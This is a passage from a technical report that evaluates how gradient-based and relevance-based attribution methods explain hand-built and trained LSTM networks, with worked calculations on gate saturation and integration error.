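A b increases the fifth counter only if the string has already contained an a. Before the first a, $h_1=0$ and the gate $i_5$ is practically 0. Afterwards, $h_1$ is above one half and the gate is open. After aaabbc, the counters hold 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0 times $v$. The score for True is $h_5+h_6+h_7$, and the score for False is again half of $\tanh(v)$.

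An a affects the output only by opening a gate. With $u=0.7$ (the value Hao uses for the main heatmaps), occlusion, input-times-gradient and IG generally give positive scores to the letters of a pair and zero to the rest. LRP passes no relevance to gates, so it credits only the second letter of each pair.

The heatmaps have similar colours, but the methods divide credit quite differently. For acb, occlusion gives the a and the b 0.53 each, because removing either would drop the output to zero. Input-times-gradient gives them 0.24 and 0.31. Exact IG gives the a 0.49 and the b only 0.04, which fits Hao's remark that the b's IG score is positive but hard to see. IG's split depends on when the gate opens along the path from the baseline. As the inputs grow from zero, the gate stays shut until they reach almost nine tenths of their full values, and the b has no effect until then. When the gate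 opens, most of the b's stored value enters the fifth counter almost at once. IG credits this jump to the a, because a small increase in the a caused it.

Saliency fails in a different way, because a position's score includes derivatives for letters that are absent from that position. In accb the two c's are irrelevant, but the saliency scores of the four letters are 0.24, 0.87, 1.55 and 1.01, so the second c scores highest and the a lowest. At the position of the second c, adding a little a would open the gate wider (0.37), a little b would complete ab (0.49), and a little d would complete cd with the first c (0.69). The derivative for the c itself is practically zero. Signed addition doesn't cause the failure here, because all the nonzero derivatives are positive and an L1 norm would give the same scores.

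Hao reports that saliency generally gives higher scores to letters near the end of the string. This is largely because more letters have come before them, so more of the absent letters would complete a pair. The decay described in the previous section doesn't explain the pattern, since the forget gates in this network are practically 1. A heatmap with this shape therefore doesn't establish that gradients are vanishing over time.

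### How far the gate is open

Hao then varied $u$ from 0.6 to 64 and computed the three gradient-based heatmaps for accb at each value. Since $v=\tanh(u)$, a larger $u$ brings the counters' step closer to 1 and pushes the network further into saturation.

The input-times-gradient score of the a is a product of five slopes, one for each operation between the letter and the output:

$$
\underbrace{u(1-v^2)}_{\text{letter to } c_1}\;
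\underbrace{(1-\tanh^2 v)}_{c_1\text{ to }h_1}\;
\underbrace{100\,i_5(1-i_5)}_{h_1\text{ to the gate}}\;
\underbrace{v}_{\text{gate to }c_5}\;
\underbrace{(1-\tanh^2 c_5)}_{c_5\text{ to }F}.
$$

At $u=0.7$, a single a sets $h_1$ to 0.54, just above the gate's threshold of 0.5. The gate is at 0.982, where it is not yet flat, and the third factor is 1.74. The a's score, which is the product of all five factors, is 0.24. At $u=1$, $h_1$ is 0.64, the gate is within a millionth of 1, and the third factor drops to 0.00007. The other four factors each change by at most 30 per cent. The a's score falls to 0.0000075, below the display threshold, although the network still classifies accb as True and the a is as necessary as before.

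| $u$ | True score | False score | Input-times-gradient, a | Input-times-gradient, b | Exact IG, a | Exact IG, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.151 | 0.245 | 3.46 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.321 | 0.0000075 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
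| 8 | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

(Own calculations; 0 stands for scores below one in ten billion, and both c's score zero throughout.)

Input-times-gradient therefore works on this network because of the choice of 0.7. With a slightly larger value, the heatmap would have shown only the b, and from $u=8$ it is blank, as Hao also found.

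The table also bears on the string aacb, where input-times-gradient gives both a's a score of zero even at $u=0.7$. Hao explains this by noting that the pair ab survives if we remove only one a. That is the right explanation for occlusion, which really does remove a letter. But the gradient is zero because two a's raise $h_1$ to 0.84 and saturate the gate completely. In accb at $u=1$ there is only one a, removing it destroys the pair, and input-times-gradient still scores it as practically zero. The two methods agree on aacb by coincidence. (Exact IG gives each of the two a's 0.13 and the b 0.27.)

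Hao describes the networks in this test as identical classifiers, but by these calculations the one in the first row of the table, with $u=0.6$, gets accb wrong. A single a sets $h_1$ to 0.491, just short of one half, so the gate is only 28 per cent open and the True score is 0.151. The paper gives the False score as half of $\tanh(v)$ in the main text and half of $v$ in the appendix. These come to 0.245 and 0.269, both higher than the True score. The a's heatmap score of 3.46, more than twenty times the output, accurately reflects a gate on the verge of opening, but the heatmap shouldn't count as one from a network that solves the task. This doesn't affect the comparison between $u=0.7$ and $u=1$.

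### Nearly identical networks with different heatmaps

According to Hao, the networks with $u=8$, 16 and 64 produce qualitatively different heatmaps, even though their values of $v$ differ by less than 0.001. This seems to conflict with a property called implementation invariance, one of the reasons for using gradients.

 

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* defines implementation invariance as the property that scores depend only on the mathematical function from inputs to outputs, not on how a network computes it. Without this property, a heatmap could carry information about the architecture instead of the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when two sets of weights give the same function, training may end at either by chance, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which. Saliency, input-times-gradient and IG all have the property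 because equal functions have equal derivatives. LRP lacks it because its sharing rules operate on the layers as built. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that compute the same function but get different LRP scores for the same input.

Hao acknowledges that the three networks do not violate the axiom, since they are not exactly equal, but argues that the intuition behind the axiom fails in practice.

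Two networks that agree on every string can still have different integrated gradients (IG) heatmaps. Implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only when the functions agree on all inputs, including the fractional letters on IG's path, which never occur in a string. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ agree whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, exact IG divides the output equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the first function, but gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$ for the second.

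Contrary to the other claim, exact IG produces almost identical heatmaps for these three networks, with scores that differ by less than a millionth. The number $u$ enters the True score only as a multiplier of the inputs, so on the path from the baseline, the network with $u=64$ goes through the same states as the network with $u=8$, but eight times as fast, and then continues into a region where almost nothing changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) discusses the general property, called affine scale invariance, that changing the units of an input leaves its IG score unchanged. The paper also shows that exact IG can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input for some common functions, but that does not apply here because all three networks receive the same string.

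The likely cause is the numerical integration, which goes wrong because, as in the previous section, all the change happens in a short stretch of the path. The gate goes from 5 to 95 per cent open while $\alpha u$ rises from 0.56 to 0.68. With 50 equal steps, the sampled values of $\alpha u$ are 0.16 apart at $u=8$ and 1.28 apart at $u=64$, so the sum can include one point from that stretch or none.

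| $u$ | 50-step sum, a | 50-step sum, b | Total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

These heatmaps, which come from this report's own calculations, differ as strikingly as the ones Hao describes, and all three fail the completeness check. At $u=64$, it would take roughly 1,100 equal steps to guarantee that the a's score is accurate to within 5 per cent.

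Hao's paper doesn't state how many steps its IG sums used, so this diagnosis is unconfirmed. The assumed 50 steps also don't exactly reproduce the reported pattern. Hao describes the a's scores as falling with $u$, but the 50-step score rises before it disappears. However, the exact scores hardly change between $u = 8$ and $u = 64$, so any real difference between the IG heatmaps must come from how IG was computed. Hao's warning therefore applies to IG as computed in practice rather than to IG as defined.

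### When a count returns to zero

LRP has its own numerical weakness, which appears in the one-counter network. On the string aabbb, the count returns to zero after aabb, and the last b takes it to $-v$. LRP divides the relevance of the final count between the previous count and the new letter, in proportion to what each contributed. The previous count contributed nothing, so the last b receives all the relevance and the first four letters receive none. We would expect two positive scores followed by three negative ones. The mistake doesn't change the total, since the scores of the two a's and the first two b's should cancel anyway.

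Hao suspected that the saturated gates caused the zeros, and tested this by replacing the constant 50 in the gates with values of $m$ from 4 to 12. At $m=4$ the gates are at 0.982, so the count leaks a little at each step and doesn't return exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing equal numbers of a's and b's.

| $m$ | Average count when it should be zero | Accuracy (%) | Strings with blank balanced stretches (%) |
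|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.0035 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | −0.00049 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Blank stretches in the heatmaps become more common as the gates saturate. Leakage through unsaturated gates makes them less common but also makes the count less accurate. In every perfectly accurate network, at least 22 per cent of strings had blank stretches.

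LRP's stabilising constant $\varepsilon$ contributes to the loss. Hao set it to 0.001. If a balanced stretch leaves a small count $c$, the LRP formula passes back to its letters only a fraction

$$
\frac{|c|}{|c|+\varepsilon}
$$

of what they would receive without the constant. By this own calculation, the fraction is about 90 per cent for the average count at $m=4$, 33 per cent at $m=7$ and 2 per cent at $m=10$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would therefore restore some of the scores in the networks whose counts only come close to zero. It wouldn't help when the count is exactly zero, because the share passed back is then zero for any $\varepsilon$.

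## Hand-built networks that simulate automata

The other two networks that Hao built track a state instead of counting. One solves the pair task and gives the same answer as the seven-counter network on every string, but most of its heatmaps highlight only the last letter. The other predicts closing brackets, and its gradient-based heatmaps are all blank. Except where credited to Hao, the individual scores below are this report's calculations from the published weights, assuming the same gate constant of 50 as in the counting networks.

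### A state rewritten at every step

A finite-state automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. Nine states are enough for the pair task, where the state has to record which letters have occurred so far, until a pair is complete and the answer can no longer change.

Hao's network has a hidden unit for every combination of a state $q$ and a letter $x$. After each step, one unit has a clearly positive value, which marks the current state and the letter just read. To get there, the network first offers the same value to every unit that belongs to the current letter:

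$$
g_{\langle q,x\rangle}=\begin{cases}\tanh(1)\approx 0.762 & \text{if } x \text{ is the current letter}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The input gates then let this value into one unit only. If the automaton was in state $q'$ and would move to $\delta(q',x)$ on reading $x$, the gates are

$$
i_{\langle q,x\rangle}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta(q',x)=q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
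$$

The forget gate is always open in the counter networks, but here it is always shut, so the cell keeps nothing from one step to the next and $c_t=i_t\odot g_t$.

On the string acb, the a puts a value in the unit for "a has occurred, last letter a". The c then puts a value in the unit for "a and c have occurred, last letter c", and the b puts one in the unit for "pair complete, last letter b". By the second step, the cell no longer holds the value from the a, and the only record of the a is which unit holds the value from the c.

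The gates read the previous state from the hidden values. Their biases set them as they should be at the start of a string, when all hidden values are zero, and a hidden value above one half overrides this setting. For a unit that should open now but would have stayed shut at the start, the gate is

$$
i=\sigma\bigl(50(2h-1)\bigr),
$$

where $h$ is the hidden value that marks the current state. A whole letter produces $h=\tanh(0.762)=0.642$, which is comfortably above the threshold.

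### Why the last letter gets all the credit

The last letter feeds directly into the unit that supplies the score. For the b in acb, the derivative is the product of the slopes of two tanh functions, $0.588\times0.420=0.25$, which is also the letter's input-times-gradient score.

An earlier letter can affect the score only through the input gates of the next step. With $h=0.642$, the input to the sigmoid is 14.2, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.0000007. Even multiplied by the large weight of 100, this slope shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size with each step back. The c therefore gets 0.0000075 and the a gets 0.0000000002. Hao reports that saliency, input-times-gradient and LRP all give only the last letter a nonzero score when the heatmap explains the predicted class. LRP does so for a different reason, because it passes no relevance to gates and this network's memory consists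 only of gates.

The heatmap resembles that of the one-unit network with two stable states, for a similar reason. Each step writes 0.642 whether the previous value was 0.64 or 0.63, which removes small errors but also the effects of small changes to early inputs.

As in the counter network, saliency scores include contributions from letters that are absent from the input. The last letter, b, scores 1.25, but only 0.25 of that comes from b itself. The rest comes from d, which would have completed cd if it had appeared in place of b.

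### What integrated gradients meets on its path

Hao found no obvious pattern in the IG heatmaps of this network. Its behaviour on fractional letters explains much of the disorder.

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the zero baseline to the string, each letter has the value $\alpha$ and the hidden value is at most $\tanh(\tanh(\alpha))$, which stays below one half until $\alpha$ reaches 0.62. Until then, no hidden value can override the biases, and the network treats every letter as if it were the first in the string. No single letter contains a pair, so the score for True remains practically zero. The network starts using earlier letters only in the last part of the path, and the score then jumps above 0.5 within a short stretch.

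IG divides the credit for this jump among the letters whose increase helps cause it. In acb, a larger a helps open the correct gate at the second step. The c also helps, because it supplies the value that passes through that gate. If the c is too small, the hidden value stays below one half and the network loses the information that an a has occurred. The c therefore gets credit for carrying the state, although deleting it would leave the pair ab intact.

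| String and calculation | a | First c | Second c | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acb, exact IG | 0.37 | 0.15 | – | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| acb, 50-step sum | 0.33 | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| accb, exact IG | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| accb, 50-step sum | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

(Own calculations, with rounded scores.)

In acb, the irrelevant c scores higher than the b, and in accb, the two c's together score higher than the a. These scores are exact, so a finer sum would not change them. They correctly describe how the network responds to fractional letters, which never occur in real strings.

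Coarse integration adds a separate error. One more c makes the jump steeper, and a 50-step sum then misses most of it. The a's computed score falls from 0.33 to 0.04, while its exact score falls only from 0.37 to 0.25. The error is visible in the total for accb, which is 0.24 instead of 0.64. If Hao's software used a similar number of steps, strings that differ by one letter could easily have had very different heatmaps.

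Heatmaps for the class that the network rejects can be even stranger. On acb, the score for False is 0 at both the baseline and the full string. In between, it rises to nearly one half while the network registers only the b, then drops when the memory switches on. Exact IG gives the b about 0.49 and the other two letters a combined −0.49 or so. These attributions correctly sum to zero, but the heatmap shows strong evidence for and against a class whose score didn't change.

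### Occlusion erases everything before the letter

Replacing a letter with the zero vector affects the two networks for the pair task differently. In the counter network, a zero vector adds nothing to any counter, so the effect is the same as deleting the letter. In the finite-state network, the forget gate clears the cell and the zero vector adds nothing to it, so all hidden values become zero, which is how the network represents the start of a string.

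Occluding a letter therefore also erases the earlier letters from the network's memory. As Hao explains, a letter gets a nonzero score exactly when the network would classify the letters after it differently from the whole string. In acb, neither cb nor b contains a pair, so occluding the a or the c reduces the True score to zero, and occluding the b leaves no letters to classify. All three letters score 0.64, including the irrelevant c.

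In abcab, the first three letters score zero because a pair occurs somewhere after each of them. Only the final a and b get any credit, although the string also contains bc and an earlier ab.

Giving this network the zero vector is not equivalent to leaving out the letter. Substituting another letter would not be neutral either, because each of the four changes at least one state. Deleting the letter and closing the gap would avoid the problem, and is possible on this task because every string of the four letters is valid. Since the two networks give the same answer on every string, a deletion would change both answers or neither, but it could still affect their scores differently. For example, deleting the first a from abcab lowers the counter network's True score but leaves the finite-state network's at 0.64.

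### A network with a stack

Hao's fourth network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket could come next. After `([` the answer is `]`, and after `([]` it is `)`. If every bracket is closed, the answer is None. The task requires a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

To hold up to $k$ open brackets, the network uses $2k+1$ hidden units. One holds the top item, $k-1$ hold the items below it, $k$ record the height of the stack, and the last shows whether the stack is empty. An open round bracket counts as 1 and an open square bracket as −1. At each step the network computes a new top item:

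$$
g_{k,t}=\tanh\Bigl(50\bigl(2^k s_t+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}2^j h_{j,t-1}\bigr)\Bigr).
$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 for (, −1 for [ and 0 for a closing bracket, and $h_{j,t-1}$ is the stored item at height $j$. Each power of 2 is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the total has the sign of the new opening bracket if there is one, and of the highest stored item otherwise. The score for ) is the hidden value of the top item, about 0.76 or −0.76, and the score for ] is its negative.

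In every heatmap that Hao shows for this network, the three gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero. Hao attributes this to the saturation of $g_t$, which is enough to explain the zeros for saliency and input-times-gradient. Hao's examples include five open brackets at once, so $k$ is at least 5, and a single open bracket then gives the tanh an input of 1,600, where its derivative is far too small for a computer to represent.

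Saturation at the full input can't explain the blank IG heatmaps. The score for ) is 0 with inputs of zero, and after a single ( it is 0.76. By completeness, the exact IG scores must add up to that difference, so they can't all be zero. The same applies to any string that ends with a bracket still open.

The numerical integration must have failed. For $k=5$, the top item is already at 99 per cent of its final value when the input reaches 0.0017. A 50-step sum takes its first gradient at 0.02, long after the change is over, so it returns zero. A 1,000-step sum returns 0.12, and getting within 5 per cent of the correct total takes about 21,000 steps. A larger stack needs even more, because each additional place doubles the steepness. Exact IG would give these strings nonzero heatmaps, though not necessarily good ones. For a fully closed string such as (), however, the score for None is the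 same at the baseline and at the input, so a blank heatmap passes the check.

LRP does much better on this network. Hao reports that it highlights the matching open bracket whenever there is one. If the matching bracket is not the last symbol, LRP also highlights the other open brackets, with smaller and smaller scores and a negative sign for those of the opposite type. These scores follow from the powers of 2. After ([[([] the stack holds ( [ [ ( and the terms of the sum for the top item are proportional to 2, −4, −8 and 16. LRP divides the score of 0.76 in the same proportions, giving the stored items 0.25, −0.51, −1.02 and 2.03.

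The correct bracket gets the highest score. The scores accurately describe the network's arithmetic, but they show less accurately what the answer depends on. Removing any of the three lower brackets would leave the answer unchanged, yet one of them gets a score larger in magnitude than the whole output. Occlusion was less consistent, missing the matching bracket in one of Hao's examples and highlighting a different bracket in two more.

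### The deletion test

To compare the methods quantitatively, Hao ran a deletion test on the two networks for the pair task, using 100 random strings that each contained at least one pair. Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score and computed a new heatmap until no pair was left. With a good method, Hao should need to remove only a small share of the string.

| Method | Counter network (% removed) | Finite-state network (% removed) |
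|---|---|---|
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Input-times-gradient | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |

Random removal required deleting 96.1 per cent of the string, while the best possible choice of letters required deleting 42.7 per cent. These figures apply to both networks because they classify every string alike. Yet IG is close to the optimum on one network and close to random removal on the other.

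The three scores of 96.0 are identical because all three methods always remove the last letter. On random strings, this can do no better than deleting letters at random, because both leave a shorter random string. If the four letters are equally likely, fewer than three letters remain on average before the first pair appears.

Occlusion appears to do well on the finite-state network, which Hao attributes to its ability to identify letters whose removal destroys a pair. But it gives the same score to every letter from the start of the last remaining pair to the end of the string, so the result depends on which of the tied letters the software removes. Always choosing the last would again mean removing about 96 per cent of the string. Always choosing the first, which does belong to a pair, would mean removing about 54 per cent of a long string of equally likely letters. Hao's figure of 52.6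 per cent is close to that, so the good result probably owes a lot to how the software broke ties.

A well-known weakness of deletion tests on ordinary text is that removing words may produce sentences unlike any the network was trained on. Hao's test avoids this problem because any string with letters removed is still a valid input, so strange inputs can't explain the low scores.

### Are these networks too extreme?

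Training is very unlikely to produce a gate constant of exactly 50 or a forget gate that is shut in every unit at every step. If these extreme weights cause the failures, the results may generalize poorly to trained LSTMs.

Studies of trained networks report different degrees of saturation. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) counted how often each gate of a trained LSTM was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many forget gates were often above 0.9, and a few almost always were, so their cells retained stored values almost perfectly. No forget gate was consistently shut. This supports Hao's counters as a model of trained networks, but not the finite-state network, in which every forget gate is shut.

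*Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a gated network has to saturate its forget gates to learn connections over long times. But some trained LSTMs work without much saturation. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) found that gate values in a German–English translation model were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) likewise found little saturation in the first layer of an LSTM that classified radio signals.

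Like saturated gates, cell updates that take only a few values are a sign of a discrete mechanism. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, found that in LSTMs trained on natural text, the vectors that update the cell take approximately two or three distinct values. According to the paper, this helps the network count how deeply phrases are nested. These updates resemble the 1 and −1 in Hao's bracket network, but the finding doesn't show that trained LSTMs contain stacks like Hao's.

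A gate above 0.9 does not necessarily block the gradient, because the slope of the sigmoid is still 0.09 where its output is 0.9. We can weaken the gates of the finite-state network and see how much of the gradient remains while the network remembers an a through a run of c's.

| Gate constant | Value of the open gate | Gradient kept per step | Kept after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9999993 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
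| 20 | 0.996 | 0.065 | 0.000000000001 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.0000006 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.014 |

(Own calculations.)

With a constant of 11, the hidden value eventually falls below one half and the network loses its record of the a. With 12, the network keeps that record, and the heatmap of a short string would no longer be blank before the last letter. The complete blankness in Hao's heatmaps therefore depends on extreme weights. The bias towards late letters depends on them less, since even the weakest gates that preserve the record leave only 1.4 per cent of the gradient after ten steps.

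The objection is also weaker when the claim being tested is general. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that researchers usually present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a given kind. Failure on one such network is enough to refute that claim, although success on one does not show that the method works on the others. They set the weights of an image classifier by hand so that it counted the pixels of certain colours and chose the most common. IG and occlusion failed their test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the images' actual background colour, a very dark grey. The zero vector's effect on Hao's finite-state network is a more drastic case of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

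In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on pairs of feedforward networks, which have no memory. They set the weights of one network in each pair by hand and trained the other on the same artificial data. When one feature could cancel the effect of another, the error of IG was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero. If something similar happens in recurrent networks, hand-built examples will exaggerate how often heatmaps are blank.

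On most of Lee and colleagues' other tests, however, the methods did worse on the trained networks. In one test, where the value of one feature set the weight of another, IG's error was zero on the hand-built network and 0.084 on the trained one. Such differences may arise partly because the trained networks had not learned the tasks perfectly, while Lee and colleagues judged the heatmaps against the intended solution. The comparison gives no general reason to think hand-built networks are harder to explain than trained ones.

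## Trained networks on arithmetic and language tasks with known relevant inputs

Gradient-based attribution works well on some trained LSTMs. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers from a longer sequence. Input-times-gradient recovered both numbers almost perfectly, while occlusion failed on subtraction. The studies below differ in how well they establish which inputs their networks used.

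### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Each step of the sequence has two features. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the first feature holds a number that counts and the second is 0. At every other step, the second feature holds a number that the network should ignore:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0\\
n_1 & 0 & n_3 & n_4 & 0 & n_6
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The network should output $n_a+n_b$ in one task and $n_a-n_b$ in the other. The numbers for subtraction lie between 0.5 and 1, and the numbers for addition can also be negative. In an older version of the task, markers point to the two numbers. Arras and colleagues left the markers out because it is unclear what score a marker should get.

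The networks, which have only 17 weights, were trained on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on sequences of 13 or 14. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third for subtraction reached a good solution. For each task, 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 were collected. An error this small shows that the networks use both numbers. In the subtraction task, a network that ignored one number would have an error of at least 0.02, because nothing else in the sequence reveals that number.

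| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
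| LRP, half to the gate | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |

The first two columns for each task give the correlation, in per cent, between each relevant number and its score. A perfect method would reach 100 for both numbers in addition, and 100 and −100 in subtraction. The share is the percentage of the total absolute score assigned to the two relevant numbers.

Contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, splits the final hidden state into one part that comes from a chosen input and another that comes from everything else. It scores the input by applying the output layer to the first part. The split requires replacing the sigmoid and tanh functions with linear approximations, which Arras and colleagues suspect fail when the gates saturate. If so, saturation can also cause errors in a method that uses no derivatives.

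### Why arithmetic suits gradients

In this test, the output has to follow each number closely. If $n_a$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the output must also rise by 0.5, with a typical error of at most 0.01 at each end. The average slope over this range is therefore between about 0.96 and 1.04. In such a small, smooth network, the slope at any single point is unlikely to differ much from this average, so input-times-gradient gives $n_a$ a score close to its value.

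Hao's hand-built networks only had to classify strings, and could do so with units whose response was completely flat. A network that responded so flatly to $n_a$ would fail at arithmetic, so the arithmetic test rules out the kind of saturation that damages gradients most. Arras and colleagues consider it a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation method.

Plain saliency did so poorly that the paper leaves out its results. We should expect this, because the derivative is close to 1 or −1 whatever the two numbers are, so it can't correlate with them.

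Addition doesn't require the network to remember any order, because it can simply sum the first feature. For subtraction, it has to treat the second number differently from the first. The following weights show one way to do this with a single hidden unit:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma\bigl(50(0.25-x_{t,2})\bigr), & f_t &= \sigma\bigl(50(x_{t,2}-0.25)\bigr),\\
g_t &= \tanh(0.05\,x_{t,1}-h_{t-1}), & F &= -20\,h_T .
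\end{aligned}
$$

The output gate stays open. When a number should be ignored, the input gate closes and the forget gate opens, so the cell keeps its value. When the second feature is 0, the input gate opens and the forget gate closes, so the cell takes in new content. This content is about $0.05n_a$ at the first of the two numbers and about $0.05n_b-0.05n_a$ at the second. Multiplying the second value by −20 gives $n_a-n_b$.

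Suppose the sequence consists of $n_a=1$, then 0.8 as the number to ignore, and then $n_b=0.5$. The correct output is 0.5.

| Method | $n_a=1$ | Ignored number, 0.8 | $n_b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Exact IG, zero baseline | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

(Own calculations, rounded.)

Occlusion gives its highest score to the number that the network should ignore. Replacing that number, 0.8, with zero makes the gates process the step as one of the two that count, and the $-h_{t-1}$ in the new content reverses the sign of the stored value. The output drops from 0.5 to −1.5. IG has the same problem on the lower part of its path, where the ignored number is too small to hold the gates in position. Arras and colleagues did not test IG on arithmetic, because it had done worse than other methods in earlier comparisons.

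They suggest that occlusion failed on subtraction because the networks had always received two numbers in training and did not work properly when one was missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers to be ignored received about three quarters of the total occlusion score, and occluding one of them leaves both important numbers in place. A more likely reason is that no step in training contained two zeros. In the example network, the two important numbers would receive about a quarter of the total score at the tested lengths, close to the 25.4 per cent in the first table. But the trained networks can't all work exactly like the example, because occlusion would then score the second number perfectly.

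The low error confirms only that the networks' outputs don't depend on the exact size of the other numbers within the trained range. They may still depend on those numbers being present. If they do, occlusion can reasonably highlight those numbers, and the assumption that they are irrelevant is partly wrong.

### How LRP treats gates

When an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, LRP has to divide the product's relevance $R$ between them. Arras and colleagues compared four rules for doing this. In the table, $z_g$ is the gate's value and $z_s$ is the signal's. The last two columns show how each rule divides a relevance of 1 when the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.5.

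| Rule | To the gate | To the signal | Gate's part of 1 | Signal's part of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | 1 |
| Half | $R/2$ | $R/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R$ | $\dfrac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R$ | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| Absolute | $\dfrac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | $\dfrac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | 0.64 | 0.36 |

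Only the first rule passed the arithmetic test. In subtraction, the proportional and absolute rules both gave the two important numbers about 15 per cent of the total score, the share they would get if all 13 or 14 steps scored equally. The proportional rule can also produce very large scores of opposite sign when the gate and the signal nearly cancel. For a sentiment classifier, the proportional rule needed a stabilising constant of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.001.

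The half rule fails because the forget gate multiplies the stored value at every step, so half of the remaining relevance goes to the gate and then to whatever controls it. After a number has been in the cell for four steps, only a sixteenth of the relevance is left, so equal numbers get different scores depending on how long the cell held them.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify the first rule with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point. They model the relevance of the product as

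$$
\hat R=c\,\sigma(u_g)\tanh(u_s),
$$

where $u_g$ and $u_s$ are the inputs to the sigmoid and the tanh, and $c$ is a constant. The nearest point at which this is zero has $u_s=0$ and leaves the gate alone. Expanding around it gives the gate a term that contains $\tanh(0)$, which is zero, so everything goes to the signal. (The expansion would be exact if the signal used a linear function instead of tanh.) In effect, the rule compares the signal with no signal while taking the gate for granted.

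### When the gates carry information

The rule works only if the gates don't carry the information we are looking for. In the follow-up chapter, Arras and colleagues report that their results on arithmetic got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that larger networks also use gates to store the values of the numbers. They don't say whether the results for gradient-based methods got worse too, so the success of input-times-gradient on networks with one cell may not carry over to larger ones.

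In another trained LSTM, a gate clearly carries information. The LSTM had to predict the final reward of a simple game from all the game's events. In the game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The LSTM had no forget or output gates, and only its own memory controlled its input gates.

When LRP assigned all relevance to the signal, the coins received relevance but the moneybag received none. According to the chapter, the network stored the moneybag in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Hao's counter network uses the same mechanism, where an early *a* lets a later *b* count, but this network learned it through training. The proportional and half rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag, although they had failed on arithmetic. The chapter shows this with heatmaps of individual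 games rather than a measured success rate, and it doesn't include gradients. Still, it shows that training can produce the kind of gating that makes hand-built networks hard to explain.

### Finding the right part of a document

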